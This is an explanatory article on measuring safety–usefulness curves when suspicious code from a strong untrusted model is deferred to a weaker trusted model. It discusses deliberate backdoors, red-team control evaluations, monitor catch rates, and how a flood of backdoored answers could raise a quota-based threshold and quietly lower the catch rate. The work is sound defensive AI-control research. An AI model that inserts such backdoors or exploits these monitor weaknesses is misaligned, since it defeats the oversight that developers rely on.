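# Measuring the safety and usefulness of deferring suspicious code to a weaker trusted model

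## What a safety–usefulness curve for deferral shows

Deferral is a safeguard against possible sabotage by an AI model. A strong model, the *untrusted model*, answers a set of tasks. When one of its answers looks too suspicious, the system discards it and uses the answer of a weaker model, the *trusted model*, to the same task. The system's operators assume that the trusted model does not insert faults on purpose. Researchers have tried deferral on programming tasks, where the worry is a *backdoor*, a deliberate, hidden fault in code that otherwise appears to work.

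A safety–usefulness curve plots the system's safety against its usefulness, with one point for each threshold of suspicion at which it defers to the trusted model. A system with a very low threshold lets few backdoors through, but it also discards a lot of good code, and the trusted model's replacements are usually worse because it is less capable at programming.

Deferral is a technique from AI control, a field that looks for safeguards that hold even if a model is misaligned, meaning that it knowingly works against its developers' intent. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's approach to such safeguards and lists replacing a suspicious action with one from a more trusted system as a possible response. Shah and colleagues describe experiments in this field as measuring a safeguard's usefulness under standard conditions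 and its safety under the worst-case assumption that the model is misaligned. The published curves from those experiments do not appear below. All numbers below come from other measurements, each cited, or from arithmetic on assumed values.

It is an open question how much safeguards generally reduce usefulness for the safety they add. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists a potential trade-off between stronger safeguards and usefulness among the challenges for policymakers, along with limited evidence on how well safeguards work across real uses. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, still lists using people and weaker trusted systems to monitor smarter untrusted systems as a research frontier.

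### One task, two possible answers

Suppose the task is to write a function that takes a list of appointments and returns the largest number one person could attend without a clash. APPS, a public collection of programming problems with tests, contains many exercises like this. The untrusted model writes twenty lines of code. A monitor, which may be the trusted model itself, reads the code and assigns it a *suspicion score*, a rating of how likely it is to contain a backdoor. Say the scale runs from 0 to 100 and this answer gets 63.

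What happens next depends on the *threshold*, the score above which the system does not accept an answer as it stands. With the threshold at 70, the code goes through. With the threshold at 50, the system defers: it drops the twenty lines, which may have been perfectly good, and hands over whatever the trusted model wrote for the same task. (Flagging the code for a human reviewer and having the trusted model rewrite it are the main alternatives.)

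The person who asked for the function gets one whether or not the task is deferred. The trusted model is the weaker programmer, so its version may well be wrong, but such errors are unintentional and count against usefulness, not safety.

Moving the threshold from 70 to 50 changed which of the two answers the system used, but not either model's code or the suspicion score. An experimenter can therefore trace a whole curve by collecting both models' answers and the suspicion scores once, then working out which answers the system would have kept at each threshold. Each threshold splits the answers into kept and deferred, and that split determines one usefulness value and one safety value, which together give a point on the curve.

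Researchers who study model cascades draw their curves the same way. In a cascade, a small model answers first and passes the cases it is unsure of to a large one. Deferral therefore goes from the weaker model to the stronger one, the opposite of the direction here. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) defines a cascade's deferral curve as a set of points, one per threshold, each giving the deferral rate (the share of all answers that the system defers) and the resulting accuracy.

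With real data, the curve is a finite set of points. For the related case of a classifier that may refuse to answer, *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) builds a curve of exactly *n* points from *n* scored examples. A smooth line on a published plot is therefore an interpolation between points.

### Two axes, two batches of answers

*Usefulness* is the share of tasks the system solves correctly, usually stated relative to the untrusted model working alone. *Safety* is the probability that the system accepts no backdoored answer, over either one answer or a stated series of answers. For a single answer, safety equals the *catch rate*, the share of backdoored answers that score above the threshold.

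The experimenter needs two batches of answers, one to measure safety and one to measure usefulness. Ordinary work from a well-behaved model contains no backdoors to catch, and a batch made up entirely of backdoored code is little use for measuring how well the system does ordinary work.

In the first batch, the untrusted model solves tasks honestly. Every deferral is a false alarm because the code is clean, and the share of clean answers that score above the threshold is the *false-alarm rate*. Only these false alarms reduce usefulness below the untrusted model's own level.

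The second requires someone to produce backdoored answers on purpose. Shah and colleagues describe the usual method, called a control evaluation, in which a red team (people playing the attacker) controls the untrusted model and tries to get harm past the safeguard. With a coding assistant, the red team might modify the model so that it inserts backdoors, while the defenders use a weaker model to look for suspicious outputs. The experimenter knows which answers contain backdoors and can easily count the ones that got through.

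The two batches must share a threshold but usually have little else in common. Each point on the curve combines a usefulness figure from the first batch with a safety figure from the second, both measured at the same threshold, so no single run produced both figures. Similarly, a car's fuel consumption is measured in ordinary driving and its crash rating in a crash test, but both describe the same car. A point therefore doesn't forecast any particular deployment, since the safety figure assumes an attack that won't happen if the untrusted model is honest.

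Because usefulness and safety are measured on separate batches, the curve is made up of small steps. Moving the threshold past one clean answer's score can change only usefulness, while moving it past one backdoored answer's score can change only safety.

### The endpoints and what lies between them

When the threshold is at the top of the scale, the system defers nothing, so it is as useful as the untrusted model alone and its safety against a backdoored answer is zero. Moving the threshold below the lowest score makes the system defer everything. Safety is then 100%, and usefulness is that of the trusted model alone.

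That last figure follows from the assumption that the trusted model inserts no backdoors, not from a measurement, so it is only as reliable as that assumption. The usefulness figures at the two ends are measured, and they don't depend on the suspicion score, which affects only the points in between.

The table below gives an example in which every input is assumed. The untrusted model solves 80% of ordinary tasks and the trusted model solves 50%. The tasks that the system defers are no harder or easier than the rest.

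| Threshold | False-alarm rate (assumed) | Catch rate, or safety for one answer (assumed) | Tasks solved (computed) | Usefulness relative to untrusted model alone (computed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top of scale, nothing deferred | 0% | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| High | 2% | 40% | 79.4% | 99.3% |
| Middle | 10% | 75% | 77% | 96.3% |
| Low | 40% | 95% | 68% | 85% |
| Below every score, all deferred | 100% | 100% | 50% | 62.5% |

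The fourth column is a weighted average. At the middle threshold, the system keeps 90% of clean answers, and 80% of those are right. It replaces the other 10% with answers that are right 50% of the time, so it solves 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 50% = 77% of the tasks.

In this example, gaining the first 75 points of safety lowers relative usefulness by less than 4 points, while gaining the last 5 lowers it by more than 22. The curve bends this way because of the assumed rates, and it does so whenever most backdoored answers score near the top of the scale and most clean ones score further down.

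A useless suspicion score would produce a straight line instead of a bent curve. *Gatekeeper* (2025), a paper on cascades, shows that deferring at random produces a straight line between the accuracies of the two models. Safety also follows a straight line, because a system that defers a random tenth of all answers catches a tenth of the backdoored ones. In the assumed example, random deferral at 10% would give the same 96.3% usefulness as the score but only 10% safety, compared with 75%. The distance between a curve and that straight line shows how much the suspicion score contributes.

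The figures in the table depend partly on the assumption that deferred tasks are of average difficulty, but they could be easier or harder than that. *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence* (2025) defines an "oracle" curve for cascades, which is the best performance attainable at each deferral rate with both models' outputs held fixed. The oracle first defers the cases where only the fallback model is right, then those where the models agree, and last those where deferring makes the result worse.

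By the same reasoning, deferring from a strong model to a weaker one can increase usefulness. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, the trusted model solves 5 that the untrusted model gets wrong. Deferring exactly those 5 would raise the number solved from 80 to 85. A monitor designed to detect sabotage does not target these tasks, but it may give clumsy code a high suspicion score, in which case some false alarms would not reduce usefulness. Or it may give the highest scores to long, intricate solutions to hard problems, which the trusted model cannot replace. Two suspicion scores with the same false-alarm rate can therefore differ in usefulness.

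### How the curve differs from a risk–coverage curve

Machine-learning researchers have long plotted a similar curve for *selective classification*, in which a model may decline to answer when its confidence is low. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) divides such a system into a classifier, a confidence score and a rejection threshold. *Coverage* is the fraction of cases the model answers, and *selective risk* is the error rate among those answers. Plotting one against the other for every threshold gives the risk–coverage curve, which *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) credits to El-Yaniv and colleagues (2010). Rejecting more cases lowers coverage, and it also lowers risk as long as confidence tracks correctness.

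Deferral works much like selective classification, but the reason for declining a case is high suspicion rather than low confidence. The important difference is that under deferral the trusted model still answers a declined task. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) points out that selective classification assumes no expert is available to take over a declined case, so the case stays unanswered.

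A false alarm reduces usefulness less under deferral than under refusal. At the low threshold in the table, the system rejects 40% of clean answers. It would solve 48 of 100 tasks if it refused the rejected ones, but it solves 68 if the trusted model does them instead. On these assumed figures, each false alarm loses an average of 0.3 of a solved task under deferral and 0.8 under refusal, so a deferring system can use a much lower threshold for the same loss of usefulness.

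Programming exercises suit deferral unusually well because each one is self-contained and the trusted model can write its solution from scratch. Shah and colleagues warn that safe fallbacks are harder to find when an agent is steering something. Doing nothing is unsafe when a car is heading towards a wall, and a less capable agent may be unable to take over safely from a more capable one halfway through.

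The vertical axes also differ, though less obviously. Selective risk is the fraction of accepted answers that are bad, whereas safety depends on the fraction of bad answers that the system accepts. Calculating selective risk for backdoors would require knowing how often the untrusted model inserts them, which nobody knows.

At the middle threshold in the table, if one answer in a thousand contained a backdoor (again an assumption), about one accepted answer in 3,600 would contain one. If one answer in ten did, the figure would be about one accepted answer in 33. Safety for a single backdoored answer is 75% in both cases. A curve that plots safety therefore doesn't require a guess about how often the model writes backdoors, but it also doesn't show how much harm to expect.

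Anyone who deploys such a system has to pick a single point on the curve. Work on selective classification offers some precedents for reading a curve at chosen points. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), which studies models that may abstain from scientific questions, sweeps the threshold from 0 to 1 and then reports the risk at 80% and 90% coverage. The equivalent for deferral would be to decide how much usefulness to give up and read off the safety at that point.

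The alternative is to summarize the whole curve by the area under it, which helps compare methods but averages over thresholds that nobody would use. The choice of area measure also matters. When Traub and colleagues replaced the standard measure with their own, the ranking of confidence scores changed substantially on five of six data sets.

A chosen point is also only an estimate. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) tested cascades for educational assessment and picked the cheapest threshold that kept kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, within 0.02 of the large model's score. For the pair of Claude models, the measured loss was 0.017, inside the limit, but the confidence interval ran from a loss of 0.039 to a gain of 0.005. A point on a safety–usefulness curve has a similar interval on each axis. Safety and usefulness are measured on separate batches,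 so a large sample of ordinary work doesn't narrow the safety interval.

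## Choosing programming tasks and deciding which answers are correct

Measuring usefulness means deciding whether each answer from two models is correct, often for thousands of answers. Programming exercises make this easy because each comes with test cases, which pair an input with the output a correct program should give. A computer can run an answer on every input and compare the outputs. But too few tests can let a wrong program pass, badly written tests can reject a correct one, and both errors distort the curve.

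### APPS and its two scores

APPS is a good place to start because its flaws are unusually well documented. In *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) gathered 10,000 problems from public sites where programmers practise and compete, such as Codeforces and Kattis. The dataset includes 131,777 test cases and 232,421 human-written solutions. Half the problems are for training models and half are for testing them. Problems in the testing half have an average of 21.2 test cases each.

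The problems come in three levels. The 3,639 introductory problems (such as counting the vowels in a string) suit a programmer with a year or two of experience. The 5,000 interview problems resemble questions in technical job interviews and may need data structures such as trees or graphs. The remaining 1,361 are at the level of the hardest school and university contests.

Hendrycks and colleagues scored models in two ways. The *test case average* is the fraction of a problem's tests that an answer passes, averaged over all problems. *Strict accuracy* is the share of problems for which the answer passes every test. The two scores can differ widely. On introductory problems, GPT-Neo, the best of the four models they tried, passed 14.7% of tests on average but solved only 3.9% of problems.

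A deferral experiment needs strict accuracy. Under the test case average, a function that passes 20 of 21 tests would score 95% even though it is broken. A backdoored program may well work on all but a few inputs, in which case the average would also give it almost full credit.

### One set of tests, two false-positive rates

Strict accuracy can count a wrong program as correct if the tests are too weak. Some problems in the testing half of APPS have just two tests, and some of those accept only "YES" or "NO", so a program can pass by luck. Hendrycks and colleagues checked by hand all of GPT-Neo's passing answers to problems with two or three tests. They found that 8 of the 12 answers to two-test problems were wrong, as was 1 of the 6 answers to three-test problems.

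The reported false-positive rate was nevertheless below 1%. GPT-Neo correctly solved 4 of the 890 problems that had two tests. Of its 886 wrong answers, 8 (0.9%) passed both tests.

In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) reported a false-positive rate of 60% for APPS, meaning that 60% of the passing solutions they checked were wrong. They used a small version of AlphaCode, a system for solving contest problems, then randomly chose 50 APPS problems it had solved and read one passing solution to each. The rate rose to 70% when they also counted solutions that were correct but too slow. HumanEval, a smaller set of simpler exercises, had a false-positive rate of 30%.

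The two rates differ mostly because Hendrycks and colleagues divided by the number of wrong answers, while Li and colleagues divided by the number of passing answers. Dividing the earlier hand count by passing answers gives 8 out of 12, or 67%, which is close to the 60% from Li and colleagues. Both samples are small, and the 95% confidence intervals, computed here, are about 39% to 86% for the 12 answers and about 46% to 72% for the 50 that Li and colleagues checked.

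A usefulness score is a count of passing answers, so the relevant error rate is the share of passing answers that are wrong. On the two-test problems, GPT-Neo's measured score was 12 out of 890 (1.3%), but its true score was 4 out of 890 (0.4%). Describing the error as "under 1%" is accurate in percentage points, but the measured score is three times the true one.

Neither figure carries over to a stronger model. If a model solved 80% of problems correctly and the tests let through 0.9% of its wrong answers (both assumed), about one passing answer in 450 would be wrong. The true share is probably higher, because a strong model's mistakes are more likely to be near misses, which thin tests often let through. The 60% came from a weak model that had 10,000 attempts at each problem, which gave a wrong program 10,000 chances to pass the tests. Li and colleagues note that drawing fewer samples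 tends to lower the rate.

### What weak tests do to the curve

Wrong answers that pass the tests count as useful, which places the whole curve too high on the usefulness axis. Weak tests also make it harder to tell a bug from a backdoor. For example, an answer for the function that counts how many appointments one person could attend without a clash might treat back-to-back appointments as clashing when the task says they don't. If no test includes back-to-back appointments, the answer passes but fails on that particular kind of input, as a backdoored answer would.

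An accidental bug and a deliberate backdoor could be the same line of code. The experimenter knows that the flaws in the batch of attacks are deliberate, but in the batch of honest work, an answer with the same flaw looks correct and clean if the tests miss it. If the monitor gives that answer a high suspicion score, the experimenter records a false alarm, even though the monitor has flagged a real bug and the trusted model's replacement might be an improvement. Better tests would at least mark the original answer as wrong.

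The effect on the gap between the two models is harder to predict. That gap determines how much each false alarm appears to reduce usefulness. An answer's chance of passing depends on the model's true solve rate *a*, the probability *t* that a correct answer passes, and the probability *f* that a wrong answer passes.

measured score = *t* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*)

The table below again uses assumed solve rates of 80% for the untrusted model and 50% for the trusted one. All correct answers pass, and only the treatment of wrong answers varies.

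| Wrong answers that pass: untrusted / trusted model (assumed) | Measured scores (computed) | Measured gap (computed) | Trusted model's score relative to untrusted model's (computed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% / 0% | 80% / 50% | 30 points | 62.5% |
| 20% / 20% | 84% / 60% | 24 points | 71.4% |
| 30% / 10% | 86% / 55% | 31 points | 64.0% |
| 10% / 30% | 82% / 65% | 17 points | 79.3% |

Tests that are equally lenient with both models shrink the measured gap between them because the trusted model has more wrong answers that could pass. Unequal leniency can cancel that effect or make it much worse. In the last row, deferring a tenth of the clean answers appears to reduce usefulness by 1.7 points when it actually reduces it by 3.

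Something similar happens with real models. In *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) added tests designed to catch incorrect programs that had passed the existing ones, then rescored several models. DeepSeek V3.2 fell from 83.3% to 81.6%, and Qwen3-32B, without step-by-step reasoning, fell from 51.0% to 47.5%, so the gap between them grew from 32.3 points to 34.1. Gemini 3.0 Flash and GPT-5-Mini swapped places, though they were only 0.2 points apart both before and after.

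If the stricter verdicts are right, the old tests had passed about 9% of DeepSeek's wrong answers and 7% of Qwen's (computed from those scores). Qwen's score was still inflated more, because it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. About 2% of the DeepSeek answers that passed the old tests were wrong, as were 7% of Qwen's. Both shares are far below the 60% for APPS, but they are large enough to matter when comparing thresholds that differ by a point or two of usefulness.

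### Repaired test sets

Writing more tests can catch wrong solutions that pass the existing ones. For their CodeContests dataset, Li and colleagues randomly altered existing test inputs and kept a new input only if 30 correct solutions all gave the same output. They also dropped evaluation problems that had fewer than five hidden or generated tests, or whose tests all had the same output. The share of solved problems where a wrong solution passed the tests fell from 62% to 4%. Slow programs remained a problem, as 46% of the solutions they examined were either wrong or too slow.

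Randomly altering a test input may make it break the rules of the problem. For example, a task might promise that a network contains no loops, but the altered input might contain one. In *CodeContests+*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that only 67.1% of the generated tests in CodeContests were valid. They then ran the tests on 1.72 million programs that people had submitted to contests, each already labelled correct or incorrect. For more than 4,000 of the 10,166 problems they examined, the tests rejected almost every correct program. The two causes were invalid tests and the fact that CodeContests compares an answer with only one output, although many problems accept several.

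For CodeContests+, Wang and colleagues had a language model write three programs for each problem: one to generate tests, one to check that each test obeys the problem's rules, and one to judge outputs when several are acceptable. They then measured the share of correct programs that pass (the *true-positive rate*) and the share of incorrect programs that fail (the *true-negative rate*). "Positive" here means correct code, whereas for a suspicion score it means backdoored code. The number of problems on which both rates reached 90% almost doubled.

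In *CodeContests-O*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed a language model which correct programs its tests had rejected and which incorrect ones they had accepted, then had it revise the tests up to three times. CodeHacker goes further by analyzing an individual faulty program and searching for an input that makes it fail.

The last column below shows what the measured gap between two models would be if the true gap were 30 points. It assumes the rates are the same for both models, so the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by (*t* − *f*).

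| Test set | Rates measured by | True-positive rate | True-negative rate | A true 30-point gap measures as (computed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | Cai and colleagues | 85.2% | 81.5% | 20.0 points |
| CodeContests+, largest version | Cai and colleagues | 83.8% | 89.4% | 22.0 points |
| CodeContests-O | Cai and colleagues | 89.4% | 90.9% | 24.1 points |
| CodeContests+, standard judging | Shi and colleagues | 96.0% | 85.7% | 24.5 points |
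| The same with CodeHacker's tests | Shi and colleagues | 95.9% | 96.3% | 27.7 points |
| CodeContests+, several outputs accepted | Shi and colleagues | 96.6% | 84.0% | 24.2 points |
| The same with CodeHacker's tests | Shi and colleagues | 96.4% | 96.1% | 27.7 points |

The two groups' figures aren't directly comparable. Shi and colleagues used 2,000 problems and only C++ programs, and they removed invalid tests before measuring, which probably explains some of their higher true-positive rates.

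The improvements may also be somewhat overstated. Cai and colleagues used known correct and incorrect programs to revise their tests, then evaluated the tests on the full pool of such programs. Before any revision, their tests scored 86.0% and 89.4%, so the feedback added about 3 points to one rate and 1.5 to the other. CodeHacker writes its tests against programs already known to have wrongly passed, so new kinds of mistakes may get past its tests more often than the roughly 4% in the table. All of these rates are for programs written by people. Language models may make different mistakes, and a backdoor's author would be trying to get past the tests.

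### Tests that reject correct answers

The errors can also run the other way. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks based on real bug reports from public Python projects, and until recently AI companies routinely reported scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks.

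In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the task never mentioned. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the problem description, so a working fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which were chosen because a strong model had trouble with them. OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks. The 59.4% comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full set. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now also labels the benchmark "Flawed".

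OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew that advice later in 2026, after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, with a human making the final judgment, and this process confirmed 200 as broken. Engineers reviewed them separately and confirmed 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall. The engineers chose overly lenient tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

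The best models had meanwhile reached a pass rate of 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, these models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. An incomplete fix can pass lenient tests, and a model can meet an unstated requirement by guessing or remembering the original fix.

Overly strict tests reject some correct answers. This lowers both models' scores on a deferral curve and usually narrows the gap between them, since more of the stronger model's answers are correct to begin with. But the tests may reject a larger share of one model's correct answers, because a model that happens to follow the original project's conventions will lose fewer than one that solves the problem in its own way.

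### Public problems in training data

Memorization can distort results on any task set built from public material. The problems in APPS came from public websites, and Hendrycks and colleagues put them online with their solutions, so a model trained on public code may have seen both. They argued in 2021 that memorization couldn't explain all of their results, because the models did worse on harder problems, and pure memorization should have helped equally at every level. That argument was reasonable for models that solved almost none of the problems, but it provides little evidence about later models, which were trained after the data had been online for years.

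The SWE-bench Verified audit gives direct evidence that models had seen some of the tasks in training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks, with up to 15 turns per attempt. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks, and Gemini did so for one task from its ID alone. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it mentioned a parameter that the project added in a later release. The tests required this parameter, but the task description didn't ask for it.

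Contamination can distort deferral experiments because they depend on the difference in ability between two models. The untrusted model is usually newer and larger, and it may have memorized more of the published solutions. If it has, the measured gap overstates the difference on new tasks, and deferral appears to reduce usefulness more than it would in practice. Contamination can also make safety look too high if the trusted model serves as the monitor. A monitor that has memorized a published solution could flag a suspicious departure from it, an advantage it wouldn't have on new code.

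To guard against leakage, Li and colleagues used training data that had all appeared by 14 July 2021 and test problems released after 21 September 2021. The method is sound, but it works only for models trained on data from before the test problems appeared. The 2021 problems could be in the training data of a model trained in 2026.

### Checks for choosing a task set today

Recent contest problems are a better choice than APPS for a new experiment, provided they are newer than the training data of both models. A privately written set is safer but expensive. *AetherCode* (2025) is a carefully built example of a published set, with 456 dated problems from major contests held between January 2024 and May 2025. Sixty-seven experienced competitors wrote tests to break known faulty programs, and the finished tests correctly classified all of the more than 30,000 collected solutions. However, a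 model trained since mid-2025 may have seen the problems, so an experimenter should ask each model to recall a sample of solutions before relying on any published set.

The problems' difficulty has to suit the pair of models. If both models solve nearly everything, deferral appears not to reduce usefulness, and if the trusted model solves almost nothing, deferral is little better than refusing to answer. On AetherCode's easy problems, o4-mini-high solved 65.3% and the much smaller Qwen3-8B solved 23.7%, a gap large enough to measure how usefulness changes as more problems are deferred. On the hard problems, they solved 8.0% and 0.8%. Both models date from 2025 or earlier, and a current pair would need its own trial run without a monitor.

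Before collecting any answers, the experimenter should run known correct programs through the tests and repair or drop every problem where a correct program fails. Problems with several acceptable outputs need a checking program that accepts all of them. Li and colleagues kept only problems with at least five tests and at least two different outputs, which is a sensible minimum. The experimenter should also decide in advance whether a correct but slow program counts as a solution, and apply the same time limit to both models' programs.

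The last check is to read a separate sample of passing answers from each model. Fifty per model would reveal a problem as serious as the one in APPS, but wouldn't establish that the tests are nearly perfect. If 2 of the 50 were wrong, the 95% interval for the true share of passing answers that are wrong would run from about 1% to 13% (computed). Some failing answers are worth reading too, since the SWE-bench audits found many of the worst faults there. If the two models' error rates differ, the experimenter can correct each score with the formula above before drawing the curve.

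## Scoring answers for suspicion and setting the deferral threshold

Once the experimenter has measured how many tasks each model solves, the shape of the curve depends on the suspicion scores.

### From scores to a threshold

A language model acting as the monitor can write out its suspicion score as a number. Some newer models instead return a probability for each of a few preset verdicts. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested five of these "decision models" on finding false or unsupported statements in AI-written text. Each cost 0.5% to 10% as much to run as gpt-6-sol, the general-purpose model used for comparison. Low cost is attractive because a monitor has to read every answer.

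Only the order of the suspicion scores affects the curve, so rescaling them leaves the same possible operating points as long as it preserves their order and creates no new ties. Shen (2026) proves this in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* for models that state their confidence and pass doubtful questions to a person. A suspicion score of 80 therefore doesn't have to mean an 80% chance of a backdoor.

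Suppose an experimenter has 200 clean answers and wants a false-alarm rate of 5%. The monitor scores all 200, and the experimenter sorts the scores from lowest to highest and uses the 191st as the threshold. Nine of the clean answers score higher.

The position comes from a formula that Vangala and Navya (2026), in *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages*, use for text classifiers that pass uncertain cases to a person. For *n* clean answers and a target false-alarm rate *α*, the threshold is the *k*-th lowest score:

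*k* = (*n* + 1) × (1 − *α*), rounded up

The extra 1 stands for the next answer. If that answer is clean and comes from the same source as the other 200, its score is equally likely to fall in any of 201 positions among theirs. Ten of those positions are above the 191st score, so the chance of a false alarm is 10/201, or just under 5%. Using the 190th score as the threshold would raise that chance to 11/201, or about 5.5%.

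The formula also requires at least 19 clean answers for a 5% target and at least 99 for a 1% target. With exactly that many, the threshold is the highest score in the sample.

The 5% is an average over many possible samples of clean answers. With one sample of 200, the true false-alarm rate at the chosen threshold could be anywhere from 2.4% to 8.4% (a computed 95% range). With 2,000 clean answers, the range narrows to about 4.1% to 6.0%. Vangala and Navya saw the same narrowing in practice. The rate at which their classifier met its target had a standard deviation of 6 percentage points with 20 examples, 3 with 100 and 2 with 200.

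None of these steps uses a backdoored answer, so the experimenter chooses the false-alarm rate but not the catch rate.

### Deferral rate and false-alarm rate

The deferral rate counts every answer above the threshold, clean or not. If a share *p* of all answers contain backdoors, then:

deferral rate = (1 − *p*) × false-alarm rate + *p* × catch rate

With an assumed false-alarm rate of 5% and an assumed catch rate of 57%, the deferral rate is 5.05% if one answer in a thousand contains a backdoor. Catching more backdoored answers would hardly change the deferral rate, because they are so rare. If one answer in ten contained a backdoor, the deferral rate would be 10.2%, about twice the false-alarm rate.

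When backdoors are rare, an operator can therefore estimate the false-alarm rate by counting deferrals, without knowing which answers are clean. Other systems also set thresholds by counting. Liu and colleagues passed a fixed share of each model's least confident judgments to another model. In *ReDAct*, Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) studied a small model that hands difficult steps of a household or maze task to a larger one. They treated every uncertainty score from 100 practice runs as a possible threshold and kept the one that came closest to producing a target number of handovers per run.

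Setting the threshold this way on live answers is risky if the untrusted model might be writing many backdoors. Suppose a tenth of the answers contain one, and the operator defers the most suspicious 5%. The backdoored answers take up much of that quota and push the threshold up. With the score distributions in the worked example below, the catch rate falls from 57% to about 36%, but the deferral rate stays at 5%, so the operator gets no warning from it. A fixed threshold based on clean answers avoids this problem and makes a jump in the deferral rate a warning sign.

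### Coarse ratings and tied scores

The quantile method works best when every answer has a different score, but language models tend to reuse a few round numbers. Shen prompted eleven small models for a whole-number confidence rating, and on average they used only about 20 different values per task. The median rating was between 80 and 100 for every model and task. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, gpt-6-sol gave a confidence of at least 90% for 88% of its judgments, and those judgments included 69% of its mistakes.

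The table shows how ties limit the choice of threshold. It assumes that a monitor rates 1,000 clean answers and uses only six values.

| Rating | Clean answers with this rating (assumed) | False-alarm rate with the threshold at this rating (computed) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 620 | 38% |
| 20 | 250 | 13% |
| 30 | 70 | 6% |
| 50 | 35 | 2.5% |
| 70 | 20 | 0.5% |
| 90 | 5 | 0% |

No threshold gives a false-alarm rate of exactly 5%. The formula sets the threshold at the 951st score, which is 50, so the system defers only answers rated above 50 and the rate is 2.5%. Lowering the threshold to 30 would raise the rate to 6%. On a published curve, these gaps appear as long straight segments between a few points.

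One remedy is to break ties at random. The system could defer every answer rated above 50 and a random 25 out of every 35 rated exactly 50, which gives 5%. The result lies on the straight line between the two neighbouring points, so it reaches the target without improving the monitor's ranking.

The experimenter can get a finer score, which allows more possible thresholds, by averaging several ratings of the same answer or by calculating a score from the probabilities that the model assigns to its possible outputs. Piatrashyn and colleagues used the second method, which requires access to those probabilities. A monitor that answers only yes or no gives the coarsest score, with a single point between the two ends of the curve.

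### The ROC curve and a worked example

A *receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve* plots the catch rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. It describes only the monitor, whereas the safety–usefulness curve also depends on how well the two models program.

The *area under the ROC curve* is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored answer scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, counting a tie as half. An area of 0.5 means the score is no better than chance, and an area of 1 means every backdoored answer scores higher than every clean one.

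For a worked example, assume that clean answers' scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Backdoored answers' scores have the same spread, but their mean is higher by *d*. Writing Φ(*x*) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*, the area is:

area = Φ(*d* / √2)

An area of 0.90 requires *d* = 1.81. For a 5% false-alarm rate, the threshold must be 1.645, because 5% of a standard normal distribution lies above that value. The catch rate is then Φ(1.81 − 1.645), or about 57%. The table shows the same calculation for other false-alarm rates. Its last column shows the loss in solved tasks, at 0.3 of a task per false alarm, as in the earlier example.

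| False-alarm rate (chosen) | Catch rate (computed) | Points of catch rate gained per extra point of false alarms (computed) | Solved tasks lost per 100 (computed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30% | 30 | 0.3 |
| 5% | 57% | 6.6 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 70% | 2.7 | 3 |
| 20% | 83% | 1.3 | 6 |
| 30% | 90% | 0.7 | 9 |

Lowering the threshold has quickly diminishing returns. Raising the false alarm rate from 0% to 1% adds 30 percentage points to the catch rate, but between 20% and 30%, each extra point adds less than one. Each point of false alarms loses 0.3 of a task per 100, so gaining another point of catch rate means losing more tasks as the threshold falls.

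Scores at the threshold that gives a 1% false-alarm rate are 13 times as common among backdoored answers as among clean ones. At the threshold for a 10% rate they are only twice as common, and at 18% they are equally common. Lowering the threshold further raises the false-alarm rate faster than it raises the share of backdoored answers caught.

### Why the area is not enough

The 30% catch rate at 1% false alarms assumes that both groups of scores have the same spread, so an area of 0.90 doesn't guarantee it. If the backdoored scores were spread twice as widely as the clean ones, with the area still at 0.90, the catch rate at 1% false alarms would be 61%. If they were spread half as widely as the clean ones, it would be 4%. At 30% false alarms the order reverses, with a catch rate of 88% for the wider spread and 97% for the narrower one.

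A wide spread in the backdoors' suspicion scores helps at low false-alarm rates because some backdoors then score far above any clean answer, whereas with a narrow spread they all look only slightly suspicious. Deferral systems will mostly operate at low false-alarm rates to stay useful, so an experimenter should report the catch rate at 1% and 5% false alarms as well as the area under the ROC curve.

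Other single-number summaries have the same weakness. Liu and colleagues compared detectors by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the catch rate and the share of clean items that pass. In a test of finding statements that a supplied source didn't support, gpt-6-sol and a decision model called pplx both scored 82.7%. But pplx caught 68.5% of the unsupported statements and wrongly flagged 3.2% of the supported ones, while gpt-6-sol caught 94.1% and wrongly flagged 28.8%.

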